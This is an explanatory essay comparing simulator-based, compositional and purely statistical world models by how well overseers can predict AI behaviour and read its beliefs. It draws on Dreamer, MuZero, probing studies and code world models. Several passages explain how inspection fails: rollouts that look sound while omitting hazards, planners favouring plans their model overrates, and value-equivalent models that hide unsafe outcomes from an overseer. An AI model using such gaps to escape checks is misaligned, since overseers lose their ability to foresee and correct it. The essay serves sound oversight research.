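# Which kind of internal world model would make an AI system most predictable to overseers

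## World models, distribution shift and what overseers need to predict

A world model is whatever in an AI system represents its surroundings and how they change, including in response to the system's own actions. Examples include the move rules in a chess program and the internal activity a household robot uses to work out where it is in a room. The idea goes back to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them.

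An AI system can hold the same knowledge as a simulator that it runs forward, a set of separate parts and rules that it combines, or a mass of statistical associations between inputs and outputs. The form matters to overseers (the people who must foresee, check or correct what the system does, and their tools). It would help them to know how the system will act in a situation that nobody has tested, and what it takes to be true when it acts. It is not obvious that any one form helps with both, or that any form helps much with either.

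### The terms, in a warehouse

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse and can choose between a short corridor, which takes 4 steps, and a long one, which takes 8. A barrier sometimes closes the short corridor. If the robot drives up to the barrier, it has to turn back and take the long corridor, and the whole trip takes 12 steps.

The state of the warehouse is the set of facts that are enough to predict what happens next: where the robot is, where the box has to go, and whether the barrier is down. The robot can't access the state directly, so it must infer what its observations, such as camera images, leave out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how an ideal agent would do this. The agent uses its history of observations and actions to compute a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in. It first projects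 its old belief forward using what it knows about how the world changes, then uses Bayes' rule to correct the result against the new observation. A neural network need not perform this computation explicitly, so "belief" is also used more loosely for what a system takes to be true, as shown by its internal states or a consistent pattern in its behaviour.

A goal is the outcome a system works towards, here the fewest steps. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what the system observes to what it does. A planner is a process that uses a world model and a goal to choose an action. A system can have some of these without the others. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a weather emulator can be a world model with no planner. A policy may also map camera images directly to wheel commands without a planner.

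If the robot does have a planner, its choice of route comes down to one number. Let p be the probability it assigns to the short corridor being closed. The short route then takes 4 steps with probability 1 − p and 12 steps with probability p, so its average cost is

4(1 − p) + 12p = 4 + 8p.

The long route is always 8 steps, so a robot that minimises the average number of steps takes the short corridor only when p is below 0.5. The short route averages 5.6 steps at p = 0.2 and 8.8 at p = 0.6.

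Throughout the robot's training, a red light beside the corridor came on whenever the barrier was down. Months after the robot starts work, the bulb fails. The barrier still comes down as often as before, but the light stays dark. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later.

Real robots encounter shifts like this. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with one instruction and the other pairing viewpoint B with a different instruction. When the researchers gave the robot the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. It had learned to choose its action from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*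 (2026) describes a bookshelf task in which a robot had to pull out a book in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. The policy succeeded only 44% of the time when tested against a white background, often pulling horizontally and bringing the upper book down.

### Three robots and a dead bulb

Take a trip on which the barrier is down and the light is dark, and three robots that differ only in their world models.

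A robot with a simulator keeps an estimate of whether the corridor is closed and simulates both trips step by step. Each simulated sequence of actions and outcomes is called a rollout. If the estimate uses the camera as well as the light, seeing the barrier raises p above 0.5 and the robot goes the long way. If it uses only the light, the robot simulates a clear corridor and drives up to the barrier.

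A robot with separate rules might store "a closed corridor adds eight steps", "a red light means closed" and "a barrier means closed" independently. When the bulb is dead, the robot can't use the rule about red lights, but it can still use the others, so it goes the long way if it has the rule about barriers. An engineer who finds that rule missing can add it without changing the rest.

The third robot has a table that links a red light to the long route and an unlit light to the short one. Nothing in the table represents the corridor being closed. The robot takes the short corridor on every trip from now on and wastes 12 steps whenever the barrier is down.

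The simulator and the rules do better here only because they had other evidence. Suppose the robot cannot see the barrier from where it chooses, and the corridor is closed on one trip in five. If the robot gives the bulb a one-in-ten chance of being dead and sees a dark light, Bayes' rule puts the probability p that the corridor is closed at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. If an engineer tells it that the bulb is certainly dead, p rises only to 20%, and the short corridor is still the better choice. So even a robot with a flawless world model will drive into the barrier on one trip in five when the bulb is dead, and an overseer can learn little from a single wrong turn about which kind of model produced it.

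The table is also the easiest of the three to predict, at least for someone who knows its two entries and that the bulb is dead. That advantage shrinks quickly as the table grows. A trained network may hold an enormous number of unlabelled associations, some of which may contradict each other. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses the phrase "bags of heuristics" for such collections of disconnected rules of thumb, which together give good answers but don't form one coherent model.

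### Where real systems fall

The three robots are extreme cases. Real systems differ in at least three ways, including how far they track a state, divide it into parts, and run it forward. A physics engine does all three to a high degree because it steps separate objects through time, so it is both a simulator and a compositional model. A neural simulator may run its state forward very well but hold it as one block of numbers, called a latent state, which represents the facts but which people cannot read directly. Every learned simulator gets its knowledge from statistical regularities in data, as a purely statistical model does, but a purely statistical model has no explicit state that it tracks or runs forward.

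Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* makes the same point with a series of solar system models from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A lookup table covers only the questions whose answers are stored in it. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, shows their future positions but not how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces. Each model can be used to answer more questions than the one before, and there is no natural point in the series at which to start using the term "world model".

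Psychologists arrived at a similar picture. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) trace it to a debate over how rats learn mazes. Some researchers thought the rats learned links between stimuli and responses, while the psychologist Edward Tolman thought they learned a map. The modern versions of these ideas are model-free control, which repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, and model-based control, which compares the predicted consequences of possible actions. Dolan and Dayan treat these as two ends of a spectrum. One method in between, the successor representation, stores for each state how likely the system is to visit every other state afterwards, so the system doesn't have to look ahead when it chooses. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026) found that when people learned a maze within arm's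 reach, mixtures of model-free and model-based control fitted their choices better than successor representations did.

Engineered systems also combine different kinds of world model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a compact simulator and use imagined trajectories inside it to train a policy. Because the policy picks the actions, an overseer who could read the simulator perfectly would still need to know how faithfully the policy reflects it. The same paper places NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 model in several categories because one network can generate video, predict the effects of actions or propose actions, depending on how users query it.

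People who disagree about whether a system has a world model are sometimes using different definitions of the term. In reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward, a world model predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term in roughly this way, and adds that the model need only reproduce as much of the world as useful prediction and control require. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this the narrow reading. Its broad reading includes any model that predicts or generates future states, even a video generator that ignores actions.

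Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "world model" in a weaker sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) says that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its internal activity onto a simplified description of the current state of the world. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose internal activity encodes its place on a floor plan. The network does not have to simulate what actions would do. The definition excludes cases where an equally simple function could read the floor plan directly from the camera image, because the information was already available in the input. It also excludes a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a stored list of move sequences, however accurate it is.

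To know what a system takes to be true, an overseer needs to find the system's representation of the present state. Knowing what the system expects from an action requires finding a predictor inside it as well. Evidence of a representation is not evidence of a predictor, because a network may encode the position of every piece on a board without being able to simulate future moves. Researchers disagree about which of these structures large trained networks contain.

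### Foreseeing actions and reading beliefs

Predictability is how accurately an overseer can say in advance what a system will do in situations not yet seen. Legibility is how reliably an overseer can translate a system's internal states into statements people understand. (Robotics uses both words for visible motion. There, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a predictable movement is what an onlooker who knows the goal would expect, and a legible one reveals the goal early. An exaggerated reach towards one of two cups is more legible and less predictable.)

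Equally competent systems can differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a formula with a single variable predicts it quite well. For two others, no simple formula captures when they succeed, and there may be no pattern at all. Other things equal, the paper prefers systems whose failures can be predicted, because their owners can avoid using them on roads where they are likely to fail. The paper also distinguishes anticipating a failure from explaining it afterwards. When a delivery robot loses a parcel, what matters is whether someone could have anticipated the loss. Overseers usually don't need to predict every movement, and it is often enough to predict where the system will succeed and where it will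 be safe.

Overseers can learn only part of what they need from watching a system at work. While the bulb worked, the three warehouse robots behaved identically, taking the long route on red and the short one on dark. An overseer could not distinguish them from a log of ten thousand such trips, yet their behaviour diverges on the first trip with a dead bulb and a visible barrier. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's behaviour in one domain can be compatible with several internal models that imply different decisions elsewhere. The paper uses the term "strong predictability" only for situations in which an observer can rule out all decisions but one.

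Overseers who look inside a system and learn what it believes still fail to predict what it will do often enough to matter. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open language model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They used probes, small models trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Before gpt-oss-20b had done any reasoning, the probes identified whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy in grid states they had not seen in training, and placed it within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted a model of gpt-oss-20b's preferences to its choices. When they forced gpt-oss-20b to act before reasoning, this preference model predicted its action in 29.2% of cases, compared with 25% for a random guess among four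 directions.

After the language model had reasoned, the share of its actions that the preference model predicted rose to 45.2%, while the share of positions that the probe placed exactly right fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. By these measures the system had become more predictable but less legible. Some of that fall may be an artefact, since the probes covered only the last three tokens before the action and the position may have stayed readable elsewhere. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but walked into it anyway, for reasons their measurements do not show.

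*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) finds a gap of the same kind in medical cases written by physicians. The study trained a linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model. Given one hazardous and one benign case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The study reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, although a ranking score and a detection rate measure different things and shouldn't be subtracted. The gap is still hard to dismiss, because the model's answers missed more than half the hazards even though the information was present inside the model.

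It is also possible to forecast a model's behavior well without reading its beliefs. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a forecaster on the reasoning texts of a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. From a single text, it estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer again and how much the answer would change if part of the question were missing. It did this more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same texts as ordinary prose, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. The forecaster doesn't explain what the model believes or why it answers as it does. It only forecasts answers to the same question or a trimmed version of it, and it needed up to 600 steps of further training to work on a new set of problems. These are smaller changes than moving a system to an unfamiliar warehouse.

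There is still reason to expect the two abilities to help each other. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that researchers should judge their understanding of a network partly by whether it lets them predict the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The paper studies 270 networks that learn to judge whether strings of brackets balance, and tests whether each network's internal activity on familiar strings can be used to predict how it will treat strings of a new kind.

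An overseer needs a more accurate reading of a system's beliefs when those beliefs are close to the point where its decision changes. An overseer who reads the warehouse robot's p as 0.1 when it is really 0.3 will still predict the right route. One who reads 0.45 when it is really 0.55 will predict the wrong route, though the error is only half as large. Even with an exact reading of p, the overseer must also know what the robot is trying to minimise to predict its route, because actions depend on goals as well as beliefs. A robot built to avoid any trip longer than 10 steps would take the long corridor even at p = 0.1.

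## The case for world models that simulate

Supporters of simulation-based world models argue that engineers can make both a system's beliefs and its goals visible to overseers. If a system chooses actions by simulating their outcomes and scoring them, an overseer can inspect the same outcomes and scores before the system acts. The overseer can also run the simulation from a hypothetical situation and see which outcome scores best, to predict what the system would do there.

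### Planning with explicit costs

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun set out a detailed design of this kind. A perception module estimates the current state, a world model predicts later states, a cost module gives worse states higher numbers, and an actor proposes actions. For each decision, the actor starts with a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, and the process repeats until the actor settles on a sequence with a low total cost. The agent carries out only the first action or first few, stores the states and costs in memory, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

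In LeCun's design, the agent's cost has a learned part, the critic, which estimates costs further in the future, and a fixed part, the intrinsic cost. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as examples of intrinsic costs. In an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, LeCun added separate guardrail costs. The planner applies the guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way and the task cost to the final predicted state. AMI Labs, the company where he now works, says it is developing agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

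Suppose the warehouse robot plans this way and relies only on the dead light. Before it moves, an overseer can compare its rollout of the short corridor with the same camera image and see that the rollout is missing a barrier. She then knows which way the robot will turn, why, and that it is making a mistake. Although the rollout is wrong about the warehouse, it correctly predicts the robot's next action because the robot acts on it.

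An overseer can do some of this with any system, for example by giving the table-driven robot the same image and seeing it choose the short corridor. With a simulator, the overseer can also see the later steps and the scores, which show what the system expects to gain. The overseer can also raise the penalty for driving near people, run the planner again and see whether the route changes.

The design has gaps of its own, though. Another module, the configurator, weights the cost terms according to the task, so an overseer who has the full list of intrinsic costs still needs to know the weights. LeCun also expects the agent to stop planning for tasks it has practised. Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model to plan with, so it trains a reactive policy to copy the planner's choices. That policy acts without using the world model, so an overseer has no imagined futures to inspect.

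### One decision inside Dreamer

The Dreamer agents show how much of this is visible in practice. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. If DreamerV3 drove the warehouse robot, it would work as follows.

1. It encodes the observation. An encoder network turns the camera image into a compact code, z, using a memory, h, of what came before. A decoder network turns z and h back into an image. The overseer can compare this with the camera's image to see what the encoding has lost. If the barrier is missing from the decoded image, the robot may have no record of it.

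2. It updates its latent state, which consists of h and z together. The new memory is a function of the previous memory, code and action: h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, z<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>). The decoder shows only the current view, so to check whether the robot remembers a barrier behind it, the overseer has to run the model forward through an imagined turn.

3. It rolls the state forward. With no new images coming in, a dynamics network predicts the next code from the memory, the actor picks an action, and the memory updates again. DreamerV3 does this for 16 steps. The decoder can turn each step into an image, which gives the overseer a short film. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a list of actions and decoded the next 45 frames, for a maze and for a four-legged robot.

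4. It scores the rollout. One network predicts the reward at each step, another predicts whether the episode will continue, and a critic estimates all the reward still to come. The overseer can read these numbers alongside the film.

5. It acts. The actor network turns the current latent state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws one. The overseer can read the probabilities.

The 16-step film covers only a small part of what the scores measure. DreamerV3 multiplies reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so an agent that earns a steady reward collects only 1 − 0.997<sup>16</sup>, or about 5%, of its discounted total in the first 16 steps. The critic estimates the other 95%, for which there are no images.

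A bigger problem for the argument is that DreamerV3 uses its rollouts only for training and skips steps 3 and 4 when it acts in the real world. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, separates planning with a model from learning in imagination for this reason. A policy that learned from imagined rollouts may never query the model again, but it can keep biases it picked up from them.

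The overseer can still produce the missing futures by running a copy of the actor inside the world model. Because the actor draws its actions at random, she would run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. Her prediction of the first action will be as reliable as the actor's probabilities, but her predictions of later actions also depend on whether the world model is right about the effects of the earlier ones.

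People can also interact directly with the newest model in the family, Dreamer 4. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. A person then used a mouse and keyboard to try tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested, which generated large structures the player had never built. In a version trained on robot recordings, people steered a simulated robot to flip a bowl or move a towel.

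An overseer could use the same controls to try out an invented situation. The part of Dreamer 4 that predicts the future has no access to the agent's current task, so the task affects its predictions only through the agent's actions. This lets an overseer use one simulator to examine the agent under different goals.

Dreamer 4 keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, while an experienced player takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond in Minecraft. In its simulations, items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Hafner and colleagues also tested Dreamer 4 in two parts of the game, the Nether and the End, for which it had seen video but no record of the players' actions. It scored 76% and 80% on two measures of image accuracy, where 0% is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them. A model trained without video of the Nether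 made poor predictions there. So the simulator can handle invented situations that combine familiar scenery and actions in new ways, but unfamiliar scenery is much harder.

### How errors grow over a rollout

In a rollout, each prediction starts from the one before, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose a rollout has a 1% chance of diverging from reality at each step and never recovers once it has. The chance that it is still on track after n steps is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which is about 85% after 16 steps, 61% after 50, and 13% after 200. The model would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step to have a 95% chance of staying on track for 50 steps. Real errors are not independent and many are harmless, but small error rates still compound quickly.

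Engineers can reduce the errors that accumulate over a long simulated video. Dreamer 4 predicts each clean frame directly, because the more common method leaves subtle errors that build up. It also adds a little noise to past frames as it generates new ones, so that small flaws in the past frames affect the new ones less.

An agent that replans after every action can often tolerate errors late in its rollouts, since it will have fresh observations by then. An overseer who wants to know where the agent will be in 50 steps has to predict without those observations. An agent may therefore act well using a world model that is too inaccurate for an overseer to forecast its behaviour.

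Something like this happens in the video game Pong. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained five published agents, including DreamerV3, and froze their world models. They then let an outside controller, trained in the real game, play inside each model for up to 512 frames. In DreamerV3's model, the ball vanished. In others, the paddle disappeared or failed to respond, or the ball reversed for no reason.

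The rollouts looked consistent when the agents' own policies chose the actions, so an overseer who had watched only those rollouts would have concluded that the simulators were sound. The faults appeared when someone asked what would happen if the agent behaved differently, which is the kind of question a simulator is supposed to answer well.

Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

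| Agent | Original agent's score | Score of new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

These results come from one training run per agent, but the pattern extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, and for each agent, the new policies did worse than the original in at least 22 games. They suggest that the world model may need to be accurate only near the agent's current behavior, because new experience keeps correcting it during training. A test of this idea gave mixed results. When they froze the world models partway through training and let the policies keep learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not.

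### Planners favour overrated plans

Planning makes model errors worse because a planner chooses the plan its model rates highest, which favors plans the model overrates. Suppose a model overrates 1% of plans, and a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good. The chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, and in that case the planner will choose an overrated one. A plan picked at random would be overrated only 1% of the time. The risk grows with the number of plans compared, and with 500 plans it is above 99%.

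The overseer inspects a rollout that the planner chose because it scored best, and errors in its favour may have raised that score. Guardrail costs have the same weakness, since the planner computes them from predicted states. If the planner compares a hundred plans and the model wrongly predicts in one of them that a worker will step aside, that plan will have no guardrail cost and may well have the lowest total cost. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and chooses it. An overseer who can't see the obstacle either will find nothing wrong with the rollout.

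The usual remedy is to keep the agent close to behaviour in the model's training data. Dreamer 4 first learns a policy by copying human players, then improves it by practising inside its world model, with a penalty for moving far from the copied policy. The world model is trained on ordinary recordings, because training it only on successful ones would make its predictions too optimistic. The penalty should also make the agent easier to predict, since it keeps the agent near human play. However, the agent loses some of the plans that made simulation attractive in unfamiliar situations.

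### Models that predict only value

A world model doesn't have to depict the world, as the ones discussed so far are meant to. A planner needs accurate estimates of how good each action is, and a model can provide them while being wrong about what will happen.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, state the idea precisely. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number for how good it is. The Bellman update of v at a state s is the average, over the actions π might take and the states that might follow, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

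T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)].

Here A is the action, S′ the next state, r the reward and γ a discount factor below 1. A learned model has its own version of this update, which uses its predicted rewards and next states. The model is value equivalent to the world, for chosen sets of policies and functions, if its updates match the world's for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half. Both outcomes are worth 5, there is no immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The true update is 0.9 × (½ × 5 + ½ × 5) = 4.5. A model that always predicts A gives the same update, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a planner that uses it will make the same choices as one with a perfect model, even though the model never predicts B.

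Now suppose the robot delivers the box in both outcomes, but in B it brushes past a worker. An overseer might value A at 5 and B at 0. Under her value function, the true update is 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, while the model's is still 4.5. The model is value equivalent under the robot's value function but not under hers. If she inspects its rollouts, she will see the robot deliver the box safely every time. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety.

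Adding functions to the set rules out more models. If the set includes every possible function and every policy, only a perfect model can match all the one-step updates. Grimm and colleagues define a weaker condition, proper value equivalence, under which a model only has to give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many models can meet this condition even when it covers every policy. All of them lead to optimal plans, but they can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect reward.

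MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, plans by simulating actions with a learned model. It encodes its observations into a hidden state and predicts the next hidden state and reward for each action it considers. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the hidden state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero searches a tree of imagined actions, favouring those with high estimated value and those that a policy network recommends.

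MuZero trains its model by running it through the actions from a stretch of real play. It adjusts the model so that predicted rewards match those received, recommended actions match those the search visited most, and values match the rewards that followed plus a later estimate from the search. None of these targets is an image or a board position. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing this training error also pushes the model towards proper value equivalence.

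*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so the researchers could compare the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned.

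The models were accurate for a few steps of the agent's usual behaviour, but their errors grew with the length of the prediction, up to the longest tested (10 steps for the first two tasks and 5 for Breakout). He and colleagues also ranked every possible sequence of 8 actions in the cart task, or 4 in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The models made larger errors on less likely sequences. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later.

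These errors limited planning too. He and colleagues removed the policy network's recommendations so that the search could explore freely, and replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts. This search had some success on the cart but did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. Restoring the recommendations kept the search closer to familiar actions, which made the value predictions more accurate on the cart, where the researchers measured this. MuZero's skill therefore depends on its policy network as well as its model. They caution that their results may not apply to agents with other training signals.

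An overseer can still predict MuZero's next move by running its search on the position in question. She could do the same with any program she had a copy of, without understanding how it works. But she can't confidently use the model to predict how an action that MuZero rarely takes would turn out. The search may also matter little to the final choice. According to He and colleagues, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that MuZero's planning helps mainly during training, and that in most domains the policy network alone does about as well afterwards. In He and colleagues' own three tasks, however, the full search did clearly better than the policy network.

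### Training the model to show its work

Defenders of simulation can reply that MuZero's designers chose not to train it to reconstruct images, and that other designers can choose differently. Dreamer, for example, trains its latent state to reconstruct camera images. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, this forces all the information about an observation to pass through the latent state. If a model always predicted outcome A, training would then penalise it whenever the next image showed B, regardless of the value of either outcome. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists both interpretation and learning among the decoder's purposes.

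Letting people view a world model's predictions need not reduce performance. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and found that its success depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. At least for this agent, the training that lets people view the model's predictions also makes it work well.

The Pong results show the limits of this reply, because all five of those world models learn partly from images and DIAMOND generates images directly. The ball is tiny, and a model can leave out a tiny object with almost no loss of average accuracy. An object that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image, for example, makes up about 0.1% of the picture. The same would be true of a distant pedestrian or a warning light. Value training protects small details that affect reward, but an overseer may also care about small details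 that don't.

Lu and colleagues tried adding an extra penalty for errors in the pixels around the ball. New policies trained on images from four of the five models then improved by 5.8 to 12 points, but the best still averaged only −1.0 in the real game. The method also requires someone to say in advance which objects matter, and it is hard to apply to rules or physical mechanisms, which have no particular place in the image.

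Researchers can also decode MuZero's hidden states into images. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did this for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, and displayed the whole search tree as boards. The decoded states were not always accurate, though MuZero's play remained superhuman. Some branches continued past the end of the game into positions that cannot occur, yet for a while MuZero still estimated correctly who had won. A person looking at one of those boards would see an impossible position, even though the estimate for it was still useful to the planner.

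In a 2026 lecture, LeCun says that world models should predict in an "abstract representation space" rather than be world simulators or video generators, because most detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. A driver has to foresee what other cars will do, as Meta AI puts it, but not where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. The encoder in LeCun's design may drop whatever is hard to predict. That makes longer forecasts feasible, but the encoder might also drop a rare hazard, which can be as hard to predict as a leaf. An overseer of such an agent could read the score it gives each plan, but could not see what happens in the plan unless someone trained a separate decoder or probe to translate the predicted states.

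## The case for world models built from separate parts

If each part of a world model stands for something an overseer can name, such as a barrier, a light or a corridor, she can read the model without a decoder. Supporters of compositional world models expect this to let her check each part separately and, when the surroundings change, find the part that has gone wrong and leave the others unchanged.

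### A million numbers or forty

Suppose ten yes-or-no variables describe the warehouse, such as whether the barrier is down, whether the light is on, and whether the robot is carrying a box. The warehouse then has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states. The most general model of one action, such as driving forward, is a table that gives the probability of every next state from every present state. The row for each present state holds 1,024 probabilities that add up to 1, so 1,023 of them are free to vary. The whole table has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 free numbers.

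A factored model is much smaller because it predicts each variable separately. It assumes that the next value of a variable depends only on the action and on a few present variables, known as its parents. The probability of a complete next state is then a product of ten small factors:

P(x′ | x, a) = P(x′<sub>1</sub> | parents of x′<sub>1</sub>, a) × … × P(x′<sub>10</sub> | parents of x′<sub>10</sub>, a).

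Here x is the present state, x′ the next state and a the action. For a variable with two yes-or-no parents, the model stores the probability of "yes" for each of the four combinations of the parents' values. Ten such variables need 10 × 4 = 40 numbers. If the mechanism behind one variable changes, an engineer has to revise at most 4 of them. In the full table, the same change can alter nearly every entry, because every entry includes a prediction about that variable.

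The factored model also needs less data. Ten thousand recorded steps give each row of the full table fewer than ten examples on average, but give each combination of parents 2,500. The full table has no data for a state that never occurred in training. The factored model can still make a prediction for that state if each small combination of parents occurred somewhere in training, which is the main reason to expect it to handle new arrangements of familiar things.

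These savings depend on variables having few parents. With five parents each, the model needs 320 numbers, and with ten it needs 10,240. Multiplying the separate predictions also assumes that variables don't constrain each other within a single step. If two robots reach for the same box and each has a 50% chance of getting it, the model gives a 25% chance that both end up holding it.

### Finding the broken part

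A factored model of the warehouse might have one part for the barrier, one for the length of a trip and one for the light, which depends directly on the barrier and the power supply. The light's part holds four probabilities of a red light, one for each combination of barrier position and power state. The probability is 1 when the barrier is down and the power is on, and 0 otherwise. After the bulb fails, the 1 should be changed to 0, but every other number in the model is still right.

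An overseer can find the faulty part by comparing each part's predictions with the logs. The barrier still comes down on one trip in five, and a trip that runs into it still takes 12 steps, so the predictions of those two parts match the logs. The light's part predicts red on every trip with the barrier down and is wrong every time, so she corrects one number in that part. With a neural simulator, she might notice the same error in the decoded rollouts, but she would not know which weights to change, and retraining could disturb predictions that were right.

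The separate parts also let her predict what the repair will do. With the corrected number, the robot will no longer treat an unlit light as evidence that the corridor is clear, but its estimate p will rise only to 20%, too low to change its route. It will keep taking the short corridor until someone gives it another way to detect the barrier.

All this works only if the logs record enough to show which mechanism changed. If they recorded only the light, a dead bulb would look the same as a barrier that had stopped coming down. Each shift must also change only a few mechanisms at once, which is plausible for a dead bulb but less so for a move to another warehouse. However, a theorem linking robustness to causal models suggests that a system able to handle many such shifts must have learned something like these mechanisms.

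### World models written as programs

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to write the parts of a world model as computer code. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) popularised the term "code world models" for world models written this way. The language model writes a program, which then predicts what will happen in the world. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can therefore inspect, replay and check the world model separately from the language model that wrote it.

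*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes one of the first agents of this kind. It plays simple grid games in which every state is a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. The agent starts by taking random actions and recording what each one does. GPT-4 then receives a sample of these records and writes two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward for a given goal.

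The agent tests the functions against all its records. When a prediction is wrong, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and revises the code. Revisions can make a program worse, so the agent keeps every version and chooses which to revise next. It favours versions that explain more of the records but sometimes picks ones it has rarely revised. Once a version fits all the records, a separate planner uses it to choose actions, and any new wrong prediction starts another round of revisions.

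In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, 50 actions were enough for WorldCoder to write a program of the game's rules that also worked on levels with more boxes. Standard deep reinforcement learning took over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included material about Sokoban, but that was not enough by itself, since an agent that used GPT-4 to choose each move solved only about 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes. Tang and colleagues could see that the program's rules were sound, so they could trace the failures to the planner, which could not search far enough.

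The program must also imply that the agent has some way to reach its goal, which encourages the agent to explore. Before the agent has earned any reward, it therefore has to invent one it could earn. If it is told to open a door with a key it has never found, the code may reward touching the key. An overseer can see from that line what the agent will try next, but she would be wrong to assume the agent learned the rule from evidence.

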